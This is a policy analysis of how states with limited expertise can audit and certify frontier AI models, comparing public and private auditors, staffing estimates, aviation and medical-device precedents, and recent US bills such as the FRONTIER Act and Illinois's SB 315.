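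Whether private auditors have more capacity than states depends on the resource. Private auditors can pay more, hire faster and often know the field better, while states have compulsory powers, security clearances and, in Britain's case, a larger budget. Freedman and Hadfield argue that what is missing is a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. The missing piece "isn't technical talent", they write, because METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and the big audit firms already have much of the expertise. But if a legal mandate and steady money would let private auditors grow, the same support would presumably let a public body grow too, since it could hire or contract some of the same people. Greater expertise is a reason to buy particular tests from whoever does them best.

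Even a mostly private auditing system needs a capable state. In *Both eyes open*, Bova (2024) models a market in which auditors choose between expensive, competent audits and cheap, useless ones, and the government can't tell them apart. Companies can, and some behave safely only if their auditor is competent. A flat payment to every auditor doesn't help, because the cheap ones remain more profitable. Paying for each violation found can backfire, because a good auditor deters violations and so finds few. In the model, it works better to pay all auditors unless the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught.

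Under uncertainty, private auditors in this model balance preventing disasters against slowing down harmless work better than direct government regulation does. But the government still has to force companies to use an auditor and must monitor the market well enough to discover violations that auditors miss, so a state that delegates testing still needs its own expertise. The standard version of the model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and the payments help less with about ten companies, which is closer to the real frontier. The result is deduced from assumptions, so it can't establish that private auditors would do better in practice.

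### Why a shortage of testers doesn't decide who should judge

Suppose an auditor finds that a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task from 5% to 8%. Measuring this could take biologists, engineers and hundreds of volunteers, and a state without them has good reason to pay someone else to do it. But the result doesn't settle whether the public should accept the increase in return for the model's benefits. Biologists are no better placed than anyone else to decide that, and a private auditor isn't accountable to the people who would bear the risk.

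Hadfield and Clark recognise this. They warn of a "democratic deficit" when industry makes choices that depend on values, and their proposal has governments set the required outcomes. Brundage and colleagues also want auditing to be "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". The disagreement is about how much a government can decide in advance. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". That wording leaves open whether 8% is adequate, so in practice the private verifier would decide unless a public body reviewed the case.

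A regulator that understood nothing about the tests would probably sign whatever the auditor wrote. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against deferring too much to a company's own certification, and a regulator can defer to a private auditor in the same way. The regulator needs people who can ask for the raw data, notice a weak experiment and order a second one. That takes far fewer people than running every test. Ten reviewers working 48 weeks a year could spend 96 person-weeks on each of five developers, more than three times what METR needed for its study of Anthropic.

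## Which checks should a public body carry out itself?

A public body with few skilled testers should use them for tests that combine severe risks, secret information and deep access to a model, and leave more routine work to private auditors under its supervision. Stein and colleagues recommend this division based on their comparison of nine auditing regimes. It is a sensible default, but the numbers in the comparison make it look like stronger evidence than it is. The recommendation also gives private auditors a larger role in critical tests than it first appears to.

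### The nine regimes and their scores

Eight of the nine regimes are American and one, for large online platforms, is European. The researchers chose industries that governments treat as critical infrastructure and that file many patents. For each regime they recorded who carries out each of the three steps of an audit. They then scored the industry low, medium or high on seven factors, using stand-ins, or proxies, for things they couldn't measure directly:

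- **Harm to outsiders:** the likelihood and impact of a related accident in the UK's National Risk Register.
- **Uncertainty about the risk:** the number of pages of ISO standards, and the share of standards still in preparation.
- **Cost of checking:** how invasive the test is, from a review of the logic on paper to experiments where people use the product.
- **Sensitivity of information:** the strictest secrecy rules that apply to information about the product.
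- **Market concentration:** the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares.
- **Rarity of skills:** the salary for a comparable private job.
- **Public attention:** the number of Google News results for the industry's risks from 2019 to 2024.

The first four make up what Stein and colleagues call criticality. To estimate market concentration in AI, they assumed two companies with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each. This gives an index of 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, well above the 1,000 they count as high.

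The table lists the regimes from most to least public involvement. The last column is the average of the industry's scores, counting low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. The average includes the scores for skills and public attention, which the table leaves out.

| Regime | Harm | Uncertainty | Cost of checking | Sensitivity | Concentration | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | High | Medium | Medium | High | High | 2.66 |
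| Airworthiness of aircraft | Medium | Medium | High | High | High | 2.43 |
| Medical software | High | Medium | High | Low | Low | 2.29 |
| Large online platforms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | 2.00 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | Medium | Low | Low | High | High | 1.86 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | High | Low | Low | High | Medium | 1.86 |
| Radio devices | Low | Low | Medium | High | Low | 1.43 |
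| Company accounts | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | 1.43 |
| Credit ratings | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | 1.50 |

In the four highest-scoring regimes, public bodies take part in all three steps of the audit. Across all nine industries, despite their very different histories, the ranking by score almost matches the ranking by public involvement. Only credit ratings are out of place.

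The individual scores are less convincing. To score medical software for harm, the researchers used the risk of an accident with dangerous goods, which is rated in the register as having a limited impact and a likelihood of 1–5%. Public disorder, their stand-in for online platforms, has the same ratings, yet they scored medical software high for harm and platforms low. Scoring medical software low as well would cut its average to 2.00, the same as platforms. Power grids pose a different problem for the theory. A grid failure would be catastrophic and the information is highly sensitive, but the public body is mainly involved in writing the rules.

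Stein and colleagues give frontier AI an average score between 1.7 and 2.86 on this scale, depending on how severe its risks are and how sensitive the audits turn out to be. The lower figure is close to the score for credit ratings, which private bodies mostly audit, and the higher one is above the score for nuclear cybersecurity. So a government can't use the comparison to decide how much AI auditing to do itself until it has decided how dangerous it thinks AI is.

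### Criticality, efficiency and a suitable auditor

Stein and colleagues turn the pattern into three steps, which a government applies to each kind of audit separately. Judging audits separately makes the wide range of scores less of a problem, because a government can be unsure about AI as a whole and still be fairly sure that one test is more critical than another.

Stein and colleagues propose that the government first assess how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, or if checking requires a lot of work and sensitive information, they would require an auditor independent of the developer. They would let the developer choose the auditor only when the risk is well understood and the test follows a standard procedure.

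To judge efficiency, the government then asks who already has the staff, skills and access, or could get them soonest, and how many audits there will be. A public body could examine every new reactor design but would struggle to test every new radio. When there are many audits and they don't require sensitive information, private auditors can do them faster.

Finally, the government picks the type of auditor whose strengths fit the answers. Stein and colleagues divide private auditors into those the developer selects and those a public body appoints, and they consider the second group suitable for critical audits too. Under their logic, a government can assign a very dangerous test to a private laboratory, as long as the government chooses it.

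### Three audits

#### A standard benchmark

Scale AI and the American testing center have built DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. The models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. They usually answered even when they identified a question as having a possible harmful use.

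The subject is dangerous, but running the test is not very critical. It takes only black-box access, the procedure is the same for every model, and a second evaluator can repeat it cheaply. Experts consulted by Stein and colleagues estimated that a standard benchmark run would take one to three people a week. These factors, along with the large number of models to test, favor a private auditor.

Before the run, the public body can help write the questions, as it did here, and it should make sure that developers never see them. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the company held the data back so that no model could have learned the answers. After the run, someone has to decide whether 67% is a reason to delay a release. If the subject is dangerous, the public body should make that decision, even if a private company did everything else.

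#### A white-box test for a national-security risk

Suppose testers want to know whether a model could give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon once someone has removed its safeguards. They would need access to the model's internals, and perhaps secret information about real weapons to judge its answers. They would also have to invent part of the method as they went, and if they succeeded in getting the instructions, their notes would be dangerous.

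This audit is critical on every count, and there are only a few developers to examine, so it matters less that public bodies are slow. Stein and colleagues assign it to public bodies and to outside specialists whom those bodies appoint. They suggest a joint team that also includes senior people from the developer. The developer's staff can reasonably help run the test, since nobody else knows the model as well, but they should have no part in the verdict.

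A public body can test a model itself only if it has access to it. Britain's experience in autumn 2026 suggests that a good relationship with developers may not be enough, and that even a government that is the right auditor for a critical test may need another government's permission. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review. In September the AI Security Institute had said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. AI minister Kanishka Narayan later announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

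#### A review of a developer's risk management

Accountants and security firms already do governance reviews of this kind in other industries. The work is fairly standard, and Stein and colleagues argue that it mostly doesn't involve information that would harm the public if it leaked. They would leave these reviews to a private market, with a public body to accredit the auditors and punish bad work.

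The experts' estimates for the main parts of such a review, including project management, add up to between 5 and 38 person-weeks. METR spent about 28 person-weeks on the speed of Anthropic's AI research alone, and needed data on unreleased models to assess it. The most useful review of a frontier developer is therefore likely to be harder and more sensitive than the reviews accountants are used to. Letting OpenAI's hacking tests continue in June 2026 was also a management failure, with serious consequences outside the company.

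Private firms can check a frontier developer's committees and procedures against a checklist. Reviewing how the developer handles its most dangerous models is more critical, so a public body could appoint those reviewers and read their evidence itself.

### How many people would it take?

Stein and colleagues estimated the staff a public body would need from staffing at older regulators. They divided the number of audit staff at each regulator by the revenue of the industry it oversees, then multiplied the result by the revenue of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024.

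Aviation shows how this works. The Federal Aviation Administration has about 5,140 people in flight standards and 1,354 in aircraft certification, but no published count of how many do audits. The researchers assumed that each office divides its staff equally among its listed tasks, kept the tasks that resemble auditing, and arrived at 1,822 people. They set this against $63 billion of revenue from commercial aircraft:

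1,822 ÷ 63 ≈ 29 staff per $1 billion, and 29 × 25 ≈ 720 staff for AI.

They report this as a range of 600–900. The table gives the calculation for five of the regimes and shows what the same rates would imply if the AI industry earned $100 billion, an illustrative figure.

| Regime | Audit staff | Revenue used | Staff per $1 billion | Range for a $25 billion AI industry | Same rate at $100 billion |
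|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | $0.36 billion | 67 | 1,250–2,000 | 6,700 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | $63 billion | 29 | 600–900 | 2,900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | $0.81 billion | 14 | 250–400 | 1,400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $185 billion | 6.5 | 100–200 | 650 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | $161 billion | 0.2 | Under 30 | About 20 |

Based on the more critical regimes, Stein and colleagues conclude that a jurisdiction like the United States may need hundreds of public auditors if AI remains risky and a few companies dominate it. They call the figures rough first estimates. Their nuclear figure should be 100 staff per $1 billion, not 67, because it comes from dividing 36 staff by $0.36 billion. The corrected rate implies 2,500 public auditors for AI at its 2024 revenue and 10,000 at a revenue of $100 billion.

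The result of 10,000 government testers for a handful of AI developers is absurd, partly because of the choice of revenue. For aviation, the researchers used aircraft sales. For nuclear plants, they used spending on cybersecurity products, which is tiny compared with what the plants earn from electricity. Dividing by the nuclear industry's whole income would have produced a far lower rate.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how much auditing AI needs. If a developer's sales double because twice as many people use the same model, the auditor doesn't need to repeat the white-box test. If the developer trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally, that model may bring in no revenue and still need months of testing. This method would also give a lower number of auditors after a price cut, even if cheaper access made misuse more likely. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the size of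 the industry doesn't necessarily track the demand for audits.

#### Counting tests instead

For their other estimate, they asked 11 people who knew AI auditing how much labour each test of a new model or significant update would take within one to three years if the risks were high. Three worked for developers, three for regulators, two for universities and three for non-profits. For white-box tests that try to draw out dangerous abilities and tendencies, the estimate was 10 to 100 people for a month. Judging all the evidence about the model would take another 3 to 20 people for a month.

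Suppose five developers each release four such models a year. If the public body did only the white-box tests and the judging, it would need 13 to 120 person-months per model. For all 20 models, that is roughly 22 to 200 people working all year. The British institute has 100-odd technical staff, which is within that range.

Expert red-teaming, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its wider effects on society would each also take an estimated 10 to 100 people for a month. A public body that did all of these as well would need about 70 to 700 people in total. Hundreds of people is therefore a fair guess for a government that wants to run every demanding test itself, while dozens might be enough for one that keeps only the most sensitive tests.

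These ranges are very wide, and adding the low ends together and the high ends together makes the total's range even wider. The experts gave their answers in early 2024, before models could work for hours on their own, and their estimates cover running and judging tests but not designing them. Still, the total rises, as it should, with the number of models and dangers to test for, which a government can count, and it doesn't change when a developer raises its prices.

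The mix of skills matters as much as the total number of staff. At the American regulators of aircraft and medical devices, which examine complicated products directly, at least 70% of audit staff are technical specialists, compared with fewer than 20% at the office that oversees credit ratings. An AI regulator that hired mainly lawyers and policy staff could supervise private auditors' procedures but would have trouble running a white-box test.

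### What the comparison leaves open

Stein and colleagues don't measure how well the audits work, so they assume that a regime works well when its auditors suit the industry's conditions. That is plausible, but it means the nine cases can't confirm the recommendation. If aviation had too much public involvement, or power grids too little, they would still treat both as examples to learn from.

Causation could also run the other way. The researchers measured sensitivity by government secrecy rules, and uncertainty partly by the length of technical standards. A government that has inspected nuclear plants for decades will have classified many documents and helped write many standards, so heavy public involvement could raise the sensitivity and uncertainty scores that are supposed to explain it. A long standard might also mean that engineers understand a risk well, not that they are uncertain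 about it.

Nine regimes are also too few to tell competing explanations apart. Nuclear cybersecurity and aviation score high on both sensitivity and concentration, so either factor could explain the public role. So could past accidents, or the fact that the experts happened to work for the government. The researchers describe their boundaries between low, medium and high scores as somewhat arbitrary. The August 2025 revision of the study, titled *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, still draws on nine regimes.

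They also treat public bodies as likely to be independent, except where there is political pressure, corruption or staff who hope for jobs in the industry. The American center's informal reporting line to the White House is a reason to take the risk of political pressure seriously. The former officials who disclosed it spoke anonymously for fear of reprisals against current staff, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. An auditor in that position may be independent of OpenAI but not free to publish its findings.

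### Private auditors in critical tests

Later work mostly keeps the division but draws it in a different place. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers who should design tests, as opposed to running or judging them. It proposes that government institutes design white-box tests for advanced biological weapons, because government experts can use classified information. For trials that measure whether a model helps people with unclassified biology, it proposes that governments fund several outside groups and perhaps require developers to design tests as well. It proposes the same for black-box tests of cyber misuse.

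The possible harm is severe in all three examples, so who does the work depends instead on whether it requires secret information and deep access. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn against overestimating how often security clearances are necessary. Much of the work on biological risk tests models on ordinary laboratory problems, such as explaining why an experiment failed, and a private biologist can write those questions without seeing anything secret.

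Three of the 2024 study's researchers, including Stein, also worked on this paper, so it refines their earlier view more than it confirms it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which proposes a treaty, takes a similar division from Stein and colleagues, so it adds no separate evidence either.

Brundage and colleagues disagree more fundamentally, since they want private auditors to carry out most audits of every kind. Yet some of their evidence favours public testing. They report that tests by the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Their stronger argument is that an auditor who works with several developers can spot dangers common to all of them and spread good safeguards from one to another. A public body with access to every developer could do this too, and private auditors could do little of it under confidentiality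 rules like those on METR's team at Anthropic.

The best argument for private auditors in critical tests is that a single public tester can fail. A new government may cut its budget, a minister may stop it publishing, or a foreign power may block its access. Thurnherr and colleagues warn of institutes becoming a "single point of failure" and want a varied group of funded evaluators partly for that reason. Two teams that test the same model separately can also catch each other's mistakes, which matters most when the method is new and a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

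METR's work at Anthropic and Goodfire's at OpenAI support the claim that private teams can do such tests. But these arrangements lack a public body's power to choose the auditor and insist on access. A government could supply that power by appointing the team itself.

Appointing private specialists through a public tender can take months, and they may have to wait for clearances before they can see the most sensitive material. Stein and colleagues suggest that the government keep a pool of accredited experts under standing agreements to call on when a model is ready. For a test that requires real weapons secrets, though, using the government's own scientists will usually be simpler.

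A public body also learns by doing some tests itself. Stein and colleagues found that regulators in aviation, medicine and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants and defence contractors used their continuing access to learn how the technology failed. The regulators then wrote more standardised guidelines, and private auditors could gradually take over some of the work. AI could follow the same path. A government can hand over a chemistry benchmark now, because any competent evaluator can run it and get the same score. It should be slower to hand over white-box tests for deception, because specialists still disagree about how to run them and a public body that had never tried one would struggle to recognise a bad one.

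## How does a state's capacity shape the certification scheme it can run?

A state with few testers can run a certification scheme if it lets someone else do the testing, but it needs enough expertise to notice when a certificate is wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX and the French PIP breast implants both had valid certificates while harming people. The fewer skilled people a state has, the more it has to trust the certifier's report or the developer's own rules.

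The table lists six designs, starting with the one that leaves the most work to the state. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a state licenses or recognises to verify that developers meet specified safety outcomes.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who judges | Who penalises | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct licensing | State | State, using company data as well | State | State, which can refuse a licence | Nuclear reactors |
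| Delegation to company staff | State | Company | Employees authorised by the state | State | American aircraft |
| Approved private certifiers | State or a standards body | Certifier | Certifier | State; the certifier can withdraw its certificate | Medical devices in the EU |
| Licensed IVOs | State sets the outcome, IVO the methods | IVO | IVO | State, which can also revoke the IVO's licence | The proposed FRONTIER Act |
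| Mandatory private audits | Mostly the developer, on subjects the law lists | Private auditor | Private auditor | State | Illinois's SB 315 |
| Voluntary audits | Developer | Evaluator the developer chooses | Evaluator, then the developer's board | Nobody | White House Accord |

The state has less work to do in each successive row, but it doesn't always need less expertise. Licensing IVOs may be harder than approving certifiers, because an official has to judge whether the methods the IVOs devised are good enough, whereas certifiers can be checked against a published standard.

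### Direct licensing

Under direct licensing, the state tests each model before deciding whether the developer may release it. Based on expert estimates that Stein and colleagues collected, the most sensitive tests alone would require 22 to 200 public testers for 20 new models a year. The state also has to set a pass mark, defend its refusals in court and review an approved model when its developer changes it.

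The design fails when developers submit models faster than the state can test them. If the state can test 20 models a year and developers submit 30, 10 are waiting by the end of the first year, and the newest will wait six months. Officials then have to delay models that may be harmless or examine each one less carefully.

No American measure of 2026 goes this far. China's filing system comes closest, but it relies on cheap content tests. Illinois has something resembling a licence, since from January 2027 a large developer may not operate a frontier model there without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement covers details such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts, so the state can process it without AI expertise.

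### Delegation to the company's own staff: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of Boeing's employees to certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. At the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification unit, and the FAA office that oversaw them had roughly 40 staff. The FAA set the requirements and issued the final certificate. Boeing did most of the testing, and its authorised employees judged many of the results.

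One new feature was MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. Boeing first presented MCAS to the FAA as a small addition to an existing system, able to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they didn't. False sensor readings then triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

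The FAA had delegated much of the certification work before it understood how important MCAS was. Boeing made this problem worse. In 2021 it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training airlines needed. A House committee also found a company survey in which 39% of responding employees authorised to do certification work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

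Better information would not have been enough, though. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months after the estimate.

In 2020, Congress barred the FAA from delegating certification of certain critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with authorised employees. The FAA also took over the final inspection of every new MAX, and only began handing some of that work back in September 2025. These changes didn't solve the problem. In January 2024, a panel blew off a MAX in flight, and the FAA's head told Congress that the agency had been too hands-off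 and relied too much on paperwork audits.

No 2026 measure in the United States authorises AI developers' staff in this way, though the idea is tempting because they know their models best. A state that tried it would still have to review the newest and most dangerous features itself, so it would need to be able to recognise them. It would also need to be told about changes, because giving an approved AI agent access to a new tool could matter as much as raising the limit on MCAS did, and the developer might likewise regard it as a detail.

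### Approved private certifiers: the PIP implants

European law leaves the certification of many medical devices to private firms called notified bodies. A national authority approves each firm, and the manufacturer chooses and pays the one it uses. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV approved PIP's quality system and later its design file, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel.

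For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. According to a 2017 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never tested the implants or inspected PIP's business records. With advance notice, PIP could hide the industrial silicone before the auditors came. One patient who sued argued that invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved gel.

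The French regulator stopped sales in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures and its inspectors visited the factory. By then about 300,000 women had received the implants. A German authority supervised TÜV while the French regulator was responsible for PIP, which made it easier for each authority to assume that someone else was checking.

The court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine records, but they had to act on signs of trouble. EU law now requires surprise visits at least every five years, with tests of samples, and teams from several countries and the European Commission examine the notified bodies. Raising the standard for certifiers improves a scheme only if enough of them can meet it, and the EU soon ran short. In 2023 it postponed its deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028, partly because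 the notified bodies couldn't get through the work.

Anthropic has held this kind of certification since January 2025, when an accredited private firm certified it under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers the company's management procedures and doesn't establish that any model is safe, much as approval of PIP's quality system didn't establish what was in its implants. To avoid TÜV's mistake, an auditor could compare a developer's bills for computing power with its declared training runs.

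### Licensed verifiers in a regulatory market

Hadfield and Clark would give private bodies a larger role than TÜV's. In their "regulatory market", the government sets an outcome, such as a limit on some risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. These regulators write the detailed rules and monitor developers. Every developer must hire one, and the regulators compete for that business.

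Fathom's version is optional and offers developers some protection from lawsuits if they join. Scholl notes that it also drops Hadfield and Clark's idea that private regulators could impose meaningful penalties. An IVO could then do little to punish a developer except drop it as a client and lose its fees.

By licensing verifiers, a state can avoid writing technical rules that will soon be out of date. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises that bill for taking this approach instead of putting detailed standards into law. Fathom adds that the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". Judging verifiers by results would work well for self-driving cars, because a government can count crashes per million miles, but it works badly for rare catastrophes. A worthless verifier of safeguards against biological weapons could have a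 perfect record until the first attack, so the government would have to judge its methods instead.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee. The bill would sort developers by revenue and by their spending on AI development over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would need a yearly compliance audit. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an IVO, which could demand unredacted records at any time. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

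An independent verification organisation (IVO) would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk that remains after the developer's efforts to reduce it. Suppose it thinks a model has a 0.1% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people. That is 100 expected deaths, and the model might pass if it is likely to save 200 lives through better medicine. At a 0.3% chance, the expected deaths rise to 300 and the model would fail. No current test can distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.3% chance, so the result would depend heavily on the IVO's judgement and on how generously it counts benefits.

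The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to supervise the IVOs. This official could license an IVO only after finding that every element of its plan is adequate to keep the risk of the models it assesses acceptable. The official would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to fall short. In the latter case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had found the fault and proposed an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out. This exception is sensible because it rewards an IVO for reporting faults in writing, but someone in the government must be able to judge whether the remedy would have worked.

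The government would also have to act quickly. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order in a hearing. The bill would make this the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on these grounds, so a company in Anthropic's position over Fable 5 would at least get written reasons and a chance to contest them.

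This work takes expertise that the bill does little to provide. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Under Secretary's office appears in one line of the definitions, without a budget or special hiring powers. The office would have 180 days to write the main rules. An earlier draft gave these duties to the existing testing center, authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the center pay experts above the normal pay scale. As introduced, the bill would leave an unprepared office to choose the country's most important AI verifiers, and its easiest course would be to license applicants that looked respectable. Congress could restore the earlier draft's provisions.

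#### Smaller state schemes

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. The agency has to consider an applicant's expertise, independence and methods, but it doesn't have to set any safety outcome for AI systems. Developers don't have to hire an IVO.

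The legislature considered a more ambitious intermediate version, which would have created a state commission to develop standards for auditors, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final version relies on outside expertise, through working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This is a reasonable way for a state agency to learn, though the engineers' employers will have an interest in criteria that are easy to meet.

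Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a multiyear pilot, AI Frontiers reports. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether such a system is feasible, according to DLA Piper (2026). A small pilot or a study makes more sense than a full market for a state with no AI testers.

### Mandatory private audits

A state can also require audits without licensing the auditors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares Illinois's SB 315 with California's and New York's laws and finds that only SB 315 requires independent audits. From January 2028, a developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations must hire an auditor every year.

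The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, lets the developer choose and pay the auditor but forbids either from having a financial interest in the other. The auditor must see everything reasonably necessary, assess the developer's internal controls, and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. The lead auditor must sign the report, and the developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

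The auditor will mostly check whether the developer has kept its own promises. The Act lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover, including how the company measures dangerous capabilities and secures its model weights, and requires the company to follow its framework. It doesn't set a maximum level of risk, so a cautious company with an ambitious framework could fail an audit that a careless company with a vague one would pass.

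Because Illinois sets no such limit, it needs few technical experts, but it does need investigators and lawyers because the attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue at which the audit rule starts to apply. It is also about the least that Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at the second of their four assurance levels to cost, so a developer that cared only about money would lose little by skipping a thorough audit the first time.

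State officials may also see less than the auditor does. The developer sends them the redacted report, and the Act gives them access to the report "with redactions" on request. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, but the Act gives them no clear right to it. Without the full report, officials would struggle to tell a careful audit from a superficial one.

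MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says auditors have roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Illinois doesn't have to build comparable expertise itself, because it won't approve the auditors.

#### Regulating auditors without requiring audits

California has done almost the reverse with AB 1405. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law must first join a public register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the rules in full. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, or assign anyone who held a responsible position in the audited area within the past year. They must also report any material gaps in their access, so a reader could tell whether a clean result came from a thorough search.

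Registration is much weaker than accreditation. Applicants list their qualifications and describe their procedures, but the law doesn't require the agency to test whether they can do the work. The agency may investigate when someone complains, and can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem. Almost any government could run such a scheme. But the auditor and its client are best placed to notice a lenient audit, and neither is likely to complain. The law partly addresses this by protecting the auditor's employees if they report misconduct.

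Even a register costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals the low estimate of the American testing center's entire budget.

New York relies less on outsiders. Its RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but not to get an independent audit or a certificate. The state still needs people who can read a framework critically and investigate an incident without an auditor's report to start from. If it passed, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties of these kinds on developers, so all three states' laws might matter less.

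### Voluntary audits

The White House Accord of September 2026 demands the least from the state. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
- A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
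- An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company acts on them.

This is a familiar and sensible arrangement for a large company. But the Accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. It imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge. If a board committee releases a model despite a bad report, the public may never learn about the report.

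One advantage of voluntary audits is that the company may want to learn from them. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, answers that strong legal requirements can prevent audits that are just for show. Both could be right about different companies. Voluntary schemes work best with developers that already take safety seriously, and a state needs a law mainly for the rest.

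The Accord suggests that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. California's governor has asked a group of experts whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit. The group was due to report in November. Setting such standards would supply part of what SB 813 leaves out, but the state would then need people who could tell whether an audit had met them.

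### Does a certificate protect a developer from lawsuits?

The original SB 813 would have given a certified developer a "rebuttable presumption" that it had taken reasonable care. The victim in an American negligence case already has to prove that the defendant was careless. Under the presumption, the victim would have needed evidence strong enough to overcome the certificate, and much of that evidence would have been in the developer's files.

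California's legislature removed the presumption. Under the enacted law, an audit following a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. The developer can cite the audit as a sign of care, and the victim can argue that the audit was poor. Connecticut's certificates will also help companies in court without shielding them completely. The Illinois General Assembly left existing legal remedies intact but gave private citizens no new right to sue for breaches of its Act.

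In Washington, the question has been whether to protect verifiers from liability. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the draft preceding the FRONTIER Act included a liability shield for IVOs. According to the sponsors' summary, which mentions no such shield, the introduced bill preserves generally applicable laws.

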